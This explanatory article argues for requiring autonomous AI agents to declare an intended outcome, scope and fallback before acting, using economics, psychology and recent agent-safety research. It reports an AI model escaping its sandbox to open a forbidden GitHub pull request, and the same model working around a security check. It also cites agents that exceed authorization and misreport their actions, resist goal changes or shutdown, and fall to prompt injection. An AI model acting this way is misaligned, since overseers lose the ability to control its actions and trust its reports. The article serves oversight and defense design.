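# Requiring autonomous AI agents to declare a planned outcome and a fallback before they act

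## What does it mean for an agent to commit to an outcome and a fallback?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work towards a goal over several steps. It might search a company's files, run commands on a server or book a flight, and it chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines a system as more agentic the better it can reach complex goals in complex environments, adapt to surprises, and do both with little direct supervision. Light supervision is convenient, but a user may find out what an agent set out to do only after the agent has done it.

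One way to reduce that risk is to require the agent, before it changes anything, to state the result it intends to bring about and what it will do if it cannot reach that result. This is a form of precommitment, a term from economics for giving up some of one's future options.

A language model produces only text, so it cannot access a disk or a bank account by itself. When the text contains a request to run a command or read a file, the software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. Each such action is a tool call. Because every tool call goes through the harness, the harness can also check, block and record these calls.

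### An invented example

Suppose that a database server is running out of disk space. The server holds snapshots, which are copies of the database as it stood at particular moments, and a user tells an agent to free 200 GB by deleting old ones. The agent lists the snapshots, which changes nothing, and picks twelve that together take up 204 GB. Before touching them it submits a statement. It will delete the twelve snapshots, which it names, and change nothing else. If anything unexpected appears, it will stop, restore what it moved and report to the user. (It speaks of moving because it will first put the twelve in a holding folder, check that the database still works, and only then delete them.)

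The statement is the agent's declaration. Its primary outcome, the result the agent says it will bring about, is that the twelve named snapshots are gone and at least 200 GB more is free, which anyone can check by looking at the disk. The scope is the set of objects the agent may change and how it may change them, here by moving, restoring and deleting those twelve snapshots. The fallback is to stop, restore and report. The trigger is the observable condition on which the agent must leave the main plan for the fallback. The trigger here, "anything unexpected", is loose. A harness can test whether another program has a snapshot open but not whether something is unexpected, so the wording leaves much to the agent's judgement.

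Suppose the agent has moved five snapshots when it finds a reporting job reading the sixth. It could kill the job, or skip the sixth snapshot and delete a thirteenth of about the same size. Either would free the 200 GB the user still needs, but the declaration allows neither, so the agent puts the five snapshots back and tells the user about the reporting job. The user loses no data but gains no disk space, which is a real drawback.

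### Prediction, plan, permission and commitment

The sentence "I will delete these twelve snapshots" can have four different meanings, and much confusion about declarations comes from switching between them.

A declared outcome may be a prediction. It tells the user what the agent will probably do, and the user can later check whether it was right. An agent that predicts it will delete twelve snapshots can still delete a thirteenth, in which case the prediction was wrong. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, drew a similar distinction between threats. A person who threatens to fight if attacked may only be telling the other side what he would want to do anyway. But if he threatens something he would rather not do when the moment comes, knowing what he wants gives the other side reason to doubt him, so he needs some way to bind himself to the act.

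A declaration may also be a reasoning aid. Developers often have a model write a plan before it acts, hoping this will keep a long task on course. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) separates this use from a stronger one. In one set-up, the model writes a plan, which is then given as extra text to an ordinary agent loop that chooses each action based on what it has just observed. The paper calls such a plan "declared but unenforced" because the loop can depart from it. In another set-up, the model declares one of four ways of working, such as following a fixed list of steps or splitting the task into subgoals, and a fixed rule passes the task to a program built to work that way. This declaration determines the method used in the run, but it does not specify an outcome or a fallback.

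An agent's permission to act comes from someone else, not from its own declaration. In the example, the user permitted the deletion of old snapshots, and there may be forty of them. By declaring twelve, the agent specifies which part of that permission it intends to use, but declaring more would not extend the permission. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases its system on this asymmetry. The planning model must state a goal and quote the user word for word, and a second model then judges whether the user's messages support the goal. The system treats the stated goal as a claim about what the agent should do, which only the user's own words can authorize. A genuine quotation shows only what the user said, and whether those words cover the proposed step is still a matter of judgement.

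*Bounded Agents*, a paper on the security of delegated tasks, has a formal version of the same point. In *Bounded Agents* (2026) the question whether a principal may perform an action is separate from the question whether the action is relevant to the declared task. Let S be the scope that the agent already holds and Ψ the declared intent. If the resources and the types of action in Ψ are subsets of those in S, then any action that Ψ admits, S admits too. The converse fails. Declaring an intent can therefore shrink what an agent may do and can never widen it. (The person or system that opens the session writes Ψ in this design, so it is not an agent's own declaration, though the logic carries over.)

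An agent can therefore follow its declaration and still act without permission. If it declares that it will delete the payroll archive and then deletes exactly that, it has still taken an unauthorized action, which is a change that the user's request did not permit. If it declares that it will delete twelve old snapshots and then deletes a thirteenth, the user's request may well have permitted the extra deletion, but the agent has produced a deviation, which is a difference between what it declared and what it did. Under plan approval, a reviewer (a person or a second model) who approves the list of twelve can also make that list the limit of the agent's permission.

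Finally, a commitment limits later choices. An AI agent's declaration is binding if something other than the agent's own choice limits departures from it, so the test is what happens in the harness when the agent requests the thirteenth deletion. Wang and colleagues compare two arrangements that differ in this respect. In one, a standing rule tells the model to write down its intent before each command that changes anything, but nothing reads what it wrote while the agent works. In the other, the planning model has no tools. It submits a short contract, code checks the contract's form, and a second model writes the tool call, carrying out only the part that it judges the user to have authorized. The same declaration could appear in both arrangements, but the planner needs it to reach the disk only in the second. Even then, the planner may have named the wrong snapshots, since the second model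 cannot look at the disk to check.

### Binding oneself: Schelling and Strotz

Schelling and another economist, Robert Strotz, arrived at the idea independently, and both published it in 1956. Schelling was interested in bargaining, and his central claim was that a negotiator can gain by making a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" if the other side can see it. He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory, and then repeatedly saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

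In his best-known illustration, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go above $16,000" achieves little, because the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore refuse to go above $16,000, and the seller must either accept that price or lose the sale.

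The bet binds the buyer because the forfeit is larger than the $4,000 the buyer would lose by walking away. But Schelling noticed that the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A contractual commitment is therefore weaker when the third party is easier to reach or persuade. An agent's declaration has the same weakness wherever a reviewer can waive it, and the agent can ask for a waiver as often as the harness allows.

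A footnote in the essay describes a case that is closer to an agent's declaration than the house is. Police officers carry numbered traffic tickets that can't be erased. Once an officer has written down the licence number, before speaking to the driver, the driver can't argue their way out of the ticket. Recording a declaration before the agent reads a persuasive web page or an odd error message would work similarly, if the harness holds the agent to the record.

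*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) examines the conflict between a person's present plans and what their later self will want. It opens with the passage of the *Odyssey* in which the hero orders his crew to tie him fast and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz modeled a consumer who must spread a fixed stock of goods over time. At date τ, the consumer picks the path of consumption C(t) that maximizes the integral of λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t], where u is the satisfaction he gets at date t and λ is the weight he gives to satisfaction that far away. As τ moves forward, each date gets a new weight because it is now closer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that today has weight 1, tomorrow 0.5 and the day after 0.4. On Monday, Tuesday counts for 1.25 times as much as Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, it counts for twice as much as Wednesday, and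 Monday's plan no longer looks best. Strotz showed that the original plan still looks best at every later date only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, so that each further day shrinks the weight by the same factor.

According to Strotz, a person who knows this about himself can do one of two things. He can precommit, by removing the later options or by creating a penalty for using them. Or he can practise what Strotz called consistent planning, and choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. For an agent, consistent planning yields an accurate prediction, while precommitment yields a binding declaration. The distinction between removing an option and penalizing it also applies to agents. *Bounded Agents* provides a strict setting, which denies any action outside the declared intent, and two milder ones, which allow the action but log it more heavily or flag it. The milder settings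 penalize the action only if somebody acts on the log.

By the mid-1970s Schelling had moved towards Strotz's subject, self-control. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces how he applied the tactics of international conflict to people struggling to control themselves, as if each person were two rival selves.

The analogy with AI agents has limits. Schelling's negotiator and Strotz's consumer bind themselves because they expect to gain by it, whereas an agent declares a plan because a developer or user requires it to. Strotz's consumer also breaks his plan even though everything turns out as he expected, but an agent often has a better reason to depart from its plan, as when the sixth snapshot really was in use. Strotz thought people do not precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and will give something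 up to keep their options open. The same uncertainty is an objection to binding an agent to a primary outcome alone. A declared fallback partly answers this objection, because it keeps one alternative open in case the facts change and lets someone inspect that alternative before anything goes wrong.

### An early statement for AI agents

Declaring a planned outcome is not one of the seven practices Shavit and colleagues proposed for keeping agents safe and accountable. To make an agent's activity legible, they suggest showing the user its written reasoning and a ledger, which records only actions already taken. The reasoning may reveal a plan, but they caution that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write out, and that an agent asked to justify itself afterwards will probably make reasons up. They do want users to approve some actions beforehand, such as a large, irreversible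 payment. But they note that a user with many approvals to give has little time to consider each one, a problem that applies to any scheme of plan approval.

They recommend that an agent lean by default towards the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal, and that it ask when it is unsure what the user wants. Defaults like these partly serve as a fallback without anyone having to write one for the task. But they are general, and the agent in the example could not work out from "prefer the less disruptive action" whether to put five snapshots back or leave them in the holding folder.

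Shavit and colleagues come closest to the full technique when they discuss switching agents off. Suppose an agent is arranging a meeting of five people, and a user shuts it down after it has sent two invitations. They suggest that agents could always "pre-construct a fallback procedure" for such cases. In this example, the fallback is a script that tells the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. They also ask, but don't answer, whether users should be responsible for approving only actions that have a fallback. Their fallback applies when the agent is interrupted from outside, which is a narrower condition than the planned outcome proving unreachable. They expect fallbacks to become harder to provide as tasks grow longer, because ending a complicated sequence of actions gracefully might itself need an agent.

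### A technique without a settled name

No established term covers the whole practice of declaring an outcome and a fallback and then holding the agent to both, but its parts have names. Intent declaration means stating the goal before acting, and the related terms "intent contract" and "intent binding" add some form of checking. In plan approval, a reviewer accepts or rejects the plan before it runs. In plan-then-execute designs, the steps are fixed before the agent carries them out. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state, as the agent does when it puts five snapshots back. Researchers have mostly studied these parts one at a time, and no published experiment appears to test a declared outcome together with a declared fallback. A good result for plan approval therefore doesn't show whether the same agent would have stopped at the sixth snapshot.

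## Why might declaring a plan in advance make an agent safer?

No test of the full technique is available, so the case for it rests on arguments that each hold only under certain conditions. Two incidents from 2026 show the kind of behavior that a declaration would have to limit.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for long periods and at first used only internally. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to open a pull request (a proposed change to a public code repository) on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox,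 the software that blocks its access to outside systems, and then opened the pull request. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

In the other incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had to solve. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check and openly told the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that steps that look acceptable individually can add up to a result nobody would approve.

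Neither incident shows that a declaration would have prevented the behavior. In the speedrun, a declaration to post only to Slack would have repeated an instruction the model already had, and a model that can escape a sandbox might also get around a harness. But in both cases the model was blocked partway through the task and worked around the block instead of stopping.

### Four arguments and what they assume

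One argument is that planning in advance makes an agent choose its actions before it meets an obstacle or reads anything an attacker may have planted in a web page or email to redirect it (an attack called prompt injection). *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan-then-execute pattern, in which the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a third call, but it can change the body of the email. The pattern also doesn't protect against hostile text that the user has pasted into the request itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an injection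 as successful if it causes an unplanned call or corrupts a value that the plan uses, so by that definition a fixed plan gives only partial protection.

This argument assumes that the agent knows enough to plan before it reads anything untrusted. The agent in the snapshot example can't name twelve snapshots until it has listed them, and if outsiders can choose the snapshots' names, the list could contain a prompt injection. The argument also assumes that the harness enforces the plan. If the plan is only text in the model's context, later text can override it.

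A declaration also fixes what counts as success before anyone knows the result. If an agent frees only 150 GB and reports that it removed every snapshot that was safe to remove, the job could sound finished unless somebody wrote down the 200 GB target beforehand. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance for a similar reason. OpenAI argues that safety checks on long tasks must be based on the outcome that a whole sequence of actions is working towards, and a declared outcome would provide something to compare those actions with. But this helps only if the outcome is measurable and is what the user wanted. Deleting the wrong twelve snapshots, for example, could free just as much space. The support for this argument comes mostly from analogy with human research, since the incidents OpenAI describes did not involve declared outcomes.

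Declarations can also make an agent's conduct easier to check. A log of thirteen deletions doesn't show which ones the agent planned, but if the declaration names twelve, a simple program can flag the other one. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that language-model agents sometimes exceed their authorization and then misreport what they did, so an independent check like this is useful. For it to work, the agent must be unable to edit the log, and somebody must act on a mismatch. The declaration must also be specific enough for an action to contradict it, since almost any action would fit "tidy up the disk".

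The last argument is that a fallback the user has accepted in advance makes stopping a legitimate result. When the snapshot agent puts the five snapshots back and reports, it has done what it declared. If the user accepts only a finished task, an agent that meets an obstacle can only try again or fail. OpenAI notes that its previous models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, while the long-running model often kept looking for a way past it.

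Whether an agent will stop when it said it would depends partly on its training. If training rewarded only finished tasks, one sentence in a declaration may have little influence on what the agent does. Experiments that give agents an explicit option to quit offer some evidence on this. The agent must also be able to carry out its fallback. For example, an agent whose session ends tonight can't restore anything tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies to AI agents the idea, from the philosophy of language, that a promise is defective when the speaker cannot do what was promised.

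Declaring a plan has some benefits even if the agent isn't bound by it. Something must enforce the plan to keep hostile text from adding tool calls, but a reader needs only an unaltered copy of the declaration to check a result or a log. A user who mainly wants honest reports could therefore let the agent depart from its plan, as long as the departures are visible.

### What changes in an agent during a task

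Strotz's consumer had to bind himself because his preferences changed over time. A language model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it works, but its context changes. The context is the text the model receives before each step, which includes the user's request, its own earlier messages and the results of its tool calls. After several hours, the request may be a few lines among thousands. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training to improve this kept the long-running model better behaved.

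Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested how far accumulated text can pull an agent away from its goal. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with orders to maximize profit, while messages in the simulation urged them to favor low emissions. The measure of drift ran from 0, when all the money was in stocks that served the goal, to 1, when none of it was. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or close to 0. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the direct pressure, now generally drifted further, although their instructions still told them to maximize profit. Only GPT-5.1 held out consistently across the experiments. (These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.)

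A growing context can therefore affect an agent somewhat as the passing of time affects Strotz's consumer. But the consumer remembers Monday's plan and no longer wants it, whereas an agent may have lost track of its plan, in which case a reminder could be enough. A reminder would not have helped all of Menon's models. In another version of the task, the goal switched from low emissions to profit, and the newer models again took over from GPT-4o-mini. Most of them recognized the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they kept environmental stocks they should have sold. Someone who compared the final portfolio with the stated goal would have seen the error. An agent's drift is also harder to plan for than the consumer's, because it depends on what the agent happens to read, while the consumer's preferences shift only with the date and he can foresee when that will happen.

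### If-then plans in people

Psychologists have often tested advance plans in people. Peter Gollwitzer calls plans of the form "if situation Y arises, I will do Z" implementation intentions, and they are much like a trigger and a fallback. In *Goal Implementation*, Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies with over 8,000 participants, which compared people who had made such a plan with people who had only a goal. The planners did better by 0.65 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. In one study, 64% of women who had made a plan for a breast self-examination carried it out, compared with 14% of a comparison group.

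Other estimates are lower. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an effect of 0.31 across 42 studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites an earlier review of planning and health behavior, in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when participants reported their own behavior, but only from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively.

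The plans also had drawbacks. In one experiment, participants had to spot every five-letter word in a story, and some made if-then plans for "Laura" and "mouse". They caught those two words more often than people without a plan, but missed more of the other five-letter words. In another experiment, participants looked for the shortest way through mazes, and some planned to press a button whenever a green arrow appeared. The arrow correctly marked a shortcut only 30% of the time. The planners were slow to abandon the plan unless the experimenter told them they were failing.

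It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI agents. People often fail to act on a goal because they forget it. In the comparison group, 70% of the women who skipped the examination said they had forgotten. The speedrun model, by contrast, went wrong by doing too much. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer argue that if-then plans help because people notice the planned situation more readily and then respond without having to decide again. Writing a plan into a model's context may not have either effect. A harness can get a similar result with a program that automatically halts the run whenever it detects an open snapshot. But the human studies are not evidence for this approach, because its reliability comes from the code.

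*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) includes a more direct test on models. At the third step of a task, the researchers instructed some agents to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. These agents behaved less variably than agents given neutral filler of the same length. But compared with agents given no extra text, their variability was only 15% lower, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no evidence that accuracy improved. Nothing enforced the commitment and it included no fallback, so the result applies only to plans used as a reasoning aid.

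### What binding throws away

The main objection to binding an agent to a plan is that it can't then use what it learns along the way. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, measured what happens when models plan far ahead on incomplete information. In one of their two simulated settings, an agent had to find a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connected. Some agents planned only from what they had seen, for instance as far as the next unexplored room. Others guessed the missing connections, planned the whole route and planned again when the simulator rejected a move. Both approaches solved about the same share of problems. The agents that guessed made many more failed attempts, but they were faster, needing around 40% fewer calls to the model when they had reliable statistics about the layout. Results in the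 second setting, household tasks, were more mixed. When the model wrote a formal description of the problem for a separate planning program, guessing led to fewer failed attempts than planning only from what the agent had seen.

These agents were free to replan, so the experiment tested long plans rather than binding ones. An agent bound to the same guessed route would have had to abandon it at the first wrong guess. Huang and colleagues recommend relying on observed facts in high-stakes, unfamiliar settings, but those are also the settings where a user might most want a declaration. A declaration can reduce this conflict by fixing the outcome and scope while leaving the route open. The agent can also look around before declaring, as the snapshot agent did by listing the snapshots. Some discoveries will still come too late for the agent to act on, as when the snapshot agent found the sixth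 snapshot in use.

Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how often an agent's revisions to its plan would do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of revisions would each do 100 units of harm, 30% would each bring 10 units of benefit, and the rest would make no difference. Binding the agent to its plan blocks them all. Per revision, this prevents an average of 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of harm and gives up 0.30 × 10 = 3 units of benefit, a net gain of 2 for the user. If only 2% of revisions were harmful, binding would prevent 2 units of harm and still give up 3 of benefit, so the user would do better to leave the agent free. In general, binding is better when p × H is greater than q × G, where p is the share of harmful revisions, H the harm from each, q the share of useful ones and G the benefit from each. With the values of H, q and G above, the break-even point is a p of 3%.

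A user will seldom know the rate that precisely. Observing three harmful revisions in a hundred would be consistent with a true rate of either 2% or 5%, and binding is worthwhile only at 5%. The severity of the harm may be easier to judge. At a rate of 2%, doubling the harm to 200 makes binding worthwhile again, which is a reason to bind an agent when it deletes data but not when it edits a draft. The calculation also assumes that the harness blocks every revision and that the fallback has no downside. A reviewer who refused the harmful revisions and allowed the useful ones would prevent the expected harm of 5 and keep the expected benefit of 3, though reviewers take time and make mistakes.

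### Commitment and the power to stop

An agent committed to an outcome might resist a person who tries to stop it. *Empty Commitments* notes that in the early theory of software agents, commitment meant an agent's persistence in its own intentions. Menon and colleagues warn that models that resist drift may also lack corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction or shutdown. One of their experiments shows a mild form of this problem. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

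The evidence on whether models resist shutdown is mixed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models answered a series of questions. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next question would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some leading models resisted in some situations, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of the results for twelve other models may count against the view that resistance is widespread.

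One reply to the objection is that the declaration should limit what the agent may do without obliging it to finish, so an agent that stops halfway has not broken it. A human order to stop then overrides the whole declaration. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, sets similar limits. An agent must stay within the scope agreed with the user, even if going further seems to serve the user. If it can't finish within that scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval. Every scope must include a timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope, and the agent must not make evading shutdown a goal. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect these aims.

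Calling a declaration a ceiling does not remove whatever persistence the agent acquired in training, so the power to stop it has to lie outside the model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an order to stop does little good if the agent can keep using its tools. It recommends stand-down drills, in which an organization tells its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access to its systems and have stopped acting. The drills should include agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. A successful drill does not guarantee that an agent won't later find a gap in the controls, as the speedrun model did after an hour.

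The fallback also makes it harder to decide what a stop order should do. Suppose the user orders the agent to stop while five snapshots are in the holding folder. If the order overrides the fallback, the snapshots stay there until someone else puts them back. If the agent may restore them first, it keeps acting after the user has told it to stop, and the user has to trust that it is only restoring snapshots.

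## What should the declaration say?

A declaration is useful if someone can compare it with what the user asked for and with what the agent then did. The table below gives a vague and a usable version of each field for the snapshot task, using invented details. The agent's original twelve snapshots took up 204 GB. Suppose one of them is under legal hold, meaning the company must keep it for a court case or an investigation, and the agent selects a snapshot 10 GB larger in its place. The new total is 214 GB. The agent will move these twelve to a recoverable area on another disk, where the storage system keeps them for 7 days before deleting them.

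| Field | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | The user wants the disk cleaned up. | "Free 200 GB on the database server by deleting old snapshots." |
| Primary outcome | The server has enough space. | The database disk has at least 200 GB more free space than at the start, and the database still answers a test query. |
| Named objects | Old snapshots | Twelve snapshots, listed by ID, 214 GB in total |
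| Permitted and forbidden effects | Remove whatever nobody needs. | Permitted: move the twelve to the recoverable area, and move them back. Forbidden: everything else, including changing another snapshot, stopping a running program or emptying the recoverable area early. |
| Assumptions | The snapshots are safe to delete. | Each snapshot is over 90 days old and free of legal hold, and no program has it open. The recoverable area has room for all twelve. |
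| Evidence of success | The agent confirms that the cleanup worked. | The harness records free space and a full list of snapshots before and after, and the result of the test query. |
| Trigger | Anything unexpected | An assumption fails or the agent can't check it, a move or the test query fails, or the job takes more than 30 minutes. |
| Fallback and end state | Handle the problem sensibly. | Start no new moves, put back every snapshot already moved within ten minutes, and report. All twelve are then in their original place with their contents unchanged. If one won't go back, leave it in the recoverable area and alert the database administrator. |
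| Expiry | None | The agent may start no new moves after 18:00 today. |

### What goes wrong without each field

If the declaration paraphrases the user's request instead of quoting it, the paraphrase can widen the task. For example, "The user wants the disk cleaned up" would also cover log files, which the user never mentioned. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites two earlier benchmarks in which coding agents often went beyond instructions that left something open. A program can also check a quotation more easily than a paraphrase. When Wang and colleagues added a request to the planner's copy of the user's message but not to the original, their code rejected every contract that quoted the added request.

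The primary outcome needs a number and a starting point, because "enough space" leaves the agent to decide when it has finished. *Agent Contracts* (2026) separates success criteria from a minimum standard for the output, since an agent can produce work of acceptable quality and still fail the task. It also gives each criterion a weight, which may suit a written report because a report can be partly good. But if a user added up the weights for a deletion, extra disk space could make up for a database that no longer works. The snapshot task should therefore count as successful only if all its conditions hold.

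A declaration can identify the objects the agent will act on by a rule or by a list of IDs. A rule such as "snapshots over 90 days old" is quick to write, but it may cover more snapshots tomorrow than it does today, whereas a list of IDs stays the same. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an intent certificate, a short-lived record that a server creates from the user's request and compares with each proposed tool call. If the user asks the agent to delete record rec-123, the certificate covers that record, and a call to delete rec-124 fails. Often the user doesn't yet know which record to delete, and in that case Zhu and Wang use two certificates. The first lets the agent search and show the user what it found. The server issues the second, which allows the deletion, only after the user has chosen a record.

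The certificate names the objects the agent may act on and also limits what the agent may do to them. If a user asks for a new entry for 23.50, an entry for 2350 is not allowed. Zhu and Wang tested what happens when these limits are weak by having three language models write certificates and propose actions in 198 trials that involved an attack or an ambiguous request. The system accepted 40 drafts that the request did not justify. In 24 of them, the proposed entry went beyond what the user asked for, and the certificate's limits were missing or too loose to block it. All 40 remained drafts, so no harmful change took effect.

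The usable version forbids everything it doesn't permit, because nobody can list every forbidden effect in advance. Naming the shortcuts an agent is most likely to try still helps. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends that a contract state an action's invariants, the things the action leaves unchanged. Running programs are an invariant of the snapshot task, so the agent may not free the sixth snapshot by killing the reporting job.

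Assumptions are the facts that have to be true for the plan to be safe. Engineers formalize this idea as an assume-guarantee contract. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example in which the agent guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorized limit, assuming that a policy service provides valid authorization information. If the assumption is false, the agent satisfies such a contract whatever it does. That would be a bad rule for an agent that can delete data, so a declaration should require the fallback whenever any assumption fails.

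A check that gives no answer should count as a failure too. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for approving high-risk actions, such as bank transfers, only if every required piece of evidence is valid. Missing, expired, unknown or conflicting evidence blocks approval. By the same standard, if the register of legal holds is offline, the agent must not assume that a snapshot has no hold on it.

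The evidence of success should come from somewhere other than the agent's own summary. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that plan trips to meet a list of requirements. In 27 failed cases, the agent had got the correct value from a tool but then written a wrong one into the itinerary. An agent could misreport a deletion in the same way, so the harness should measure the free space itself. Adding up the listed sizes isn't a good substitute, because on some storage systems snapshots share data, and removing one frees less space than its listed size.

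A trigger should be something a program can detect. *Agent Contracts* gives four common conditions that end a contract whether or not the agent has succeeded: it has used up a budget, it has run out of time, somebody has cancelled the job, or it has hit an error it can't recover from. These are useful defaults, but none would stop the agent when it finds a snapshot in use. That trigger has to come from the assumptions of the particular task.

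The response to a trigger also needs a deadline. When a contract in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* requires a response to an event, the monitor keeps the contract open after the event because the agent could still respond later. "If a snapshot is in use, put the others back" has the same weakness, because an agent that has not put them back can always claim that it is about to. If the declaration sets a limit of ten minutes, the agent has broken it if the others are not back by then.

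The fallback should list its steps and describe the end state they are meant to produce. Without listed steps, "handle the problem sensibly" could include deleting a thirteenth snapshot. The end state is needed to tell whether the fallback worked, since an agent might restore five snapshots but damage one, completing every step and still losing data. Describing it also lets the user decide beforehand whether that result is acceptable. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes contracts for companies' AI agents, counts some refusals to proceed and some handovers to a person as satisfying a contract.

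Finally, the declaration should include an expiry time. Without one, it could still be in force next month, after somebody has placed a legal hold on one of the twelve snapshots. The expiry should prevent new moves but still allow the agent to put snapshots back. Otherwise, an agent that had moved five snapshots when the declaration expired at 18:00 would have to leave them where they were.

### Which published formats include a fallback

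Several research groups have published formats that cover some of these fields. The most elaborate is in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture for running many agents together. The paper defines an intent as seven elements: goal, constraints, authority, policies, context, success criteria and time requirements.

| Format | Limits on objects and effects | Test of success | Expiry | Fallback |
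|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent certificate (Zhu and Wang) | Yes, in separate fields | No | Yes | No |
| Intent (Sharma and Shah) | Constraints, authority and policies | Yes | Time requirements, such as a deadline | In a separate plan |
| Single-step contract (Wang and colleagues) | Objects named in the goal, plus limits on network hosts and file locations | No | None, but each contract covers at most one tool call | An error policy |
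| Plan before acting (Zhang and colleagues) | No | For each step | No | Alternatives for likely failures |

The certificate limits what the agent may do but does not describe how the task should end. Its review mode determines whether an action can run at once, must first become a draft, or must wait for confirmation. When a proposed call falls outside the certificate, the server refuses it or asks for clarification. This stops the call, but an agent that has already moved five snapshots still has no instructions for handling them.

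Sharma and Shah put the fallback in a plan, which is separate from the intent. The plan can include rules for recovery, for compensation (making up for steps already taken), for handing the problem to a person and for ending the task. The intent never changes, but the plan can have several versions, and a change after approval "may require" a new policy check. This lets the agent adopt a better fallback if it finds one, but a user who accepted the plan partly because of its fallback could end up with a different one, unless changing the fallback requires fresh approval.

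Sharma and Shah's example task is to summarize a customer incident. Its failure policy is to retry once, then try another provider, then escalate to a human. The first two steps are still attempts to reach the goal. Repeated attempts do little harm when the task is a summary, because a failed attempt leaves the customer's records unchanged. A failed deletion may already have changed something, and the example defines no end state for that case. Two of the example's success criteria, a structured summary and cited evidence, describe the form of the output, so a wrong summary could meet both. Sharma and Shah propose the architecture but do not report tests of how well agents perform under it.

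In *PIVOT*, the agent writes its own plan before it uses any tool. A standing prompt tells it to restate the goal, list the information it needs, choose a tool for each step, describe a successful result, note which steps depend on others and anticipate failures. If a tool call later fails, a second prompt tells the agent to work out why and to name a completely different approach or, if there is none, build a partial answer from what it has. The agent can receive this prompt up to three times.

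This advice works for an agent looking for a restaurant, because another search changes nothing in the world, but it would be dangerous for the snapshot agent. After finding that the sixth snapshot is in use, that agent might take "a completely different approach" by deleting a thirteenth. Its declared fallback has to be to stop looking for other ways to free the space.

Zhang and colleagues found that planning helped. Removing the planning prompt lowered scores on the travel tasks by an average of 11.4 percentage points. The drop ranged from about 2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 24 for Qwen3-235B. But they removed the whole prompt, so the result doesn't show how much the section on failures contributed. Removing the final check of the answer against the user's requirements lowered scores slightly more, by 13.3 points.

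### Who should write each field

The user should supply the authorizing words and make the decisions that depend on what they value, such as how old a snapshot must be before they can do without it. The organization can supply rules that apply to every task, such as respect for legal holds and a maximum expiry, since relying on each user to remember them would be wasteful and risky.

The agent has looked at the server, so it is better able to list the objects, assumptions and fallback steps. But it can make the scope too narrow to finish the job or wider than the job needs. AuthBench, a test that *DelegationBench* describes, asks coding agents to write rules for which files they may access, and checks whether those rules allow too little or too much.

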